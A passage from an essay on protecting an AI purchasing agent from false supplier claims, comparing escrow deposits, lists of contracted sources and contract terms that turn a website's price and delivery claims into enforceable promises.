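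The third party also has to keep the money long enough for customers to discover the fraud. Somebody then has to decide whether the data was false, which is fairly easy for a bank account number but very hard for a claim that a supplier is "reliable". If the deposit goes to whoever complains, dishonest customers will invent complaints. An honest small business may stay away because it can't set aside the cash, so the agent could lose good sources along with bad ones.

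### Lists of contracted sources and terms in the order

An operator can also restrict the agent to sources chosen in advance. Microsoft offers a version of its search tool that covers only the domains a customer specifies. Listing a website doesn't commit its owner to anything, since the owner may not know it is listed. But the operator could list only suppliers that have signed a contract. The agent's position would then be close to a fund's, though it would still miss cheaper suppliers that aren't on the list.

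A less restrictive rule lets the agent search widely but makes the chosen supplier put its claims in the purchase contract. If a supplier's website lists 5,000 boxes in five days at £0.60 each, the agent can write that price and delivery date into the order, with 10% off for each day of delay. A false delivery time that might have misled the agent is now a promise by a named business, and late delivery is easy to prove. If the manufacturer pays after delivery, it can deduct the discount without suing. A supplier that knows it can't deliver in five days will probably object to the term, which would alert the agent to a possible problem before it buys. This doesn't work for a forum complaint or a directory's ranking, because the people who wrote those aren't selling the boxes.
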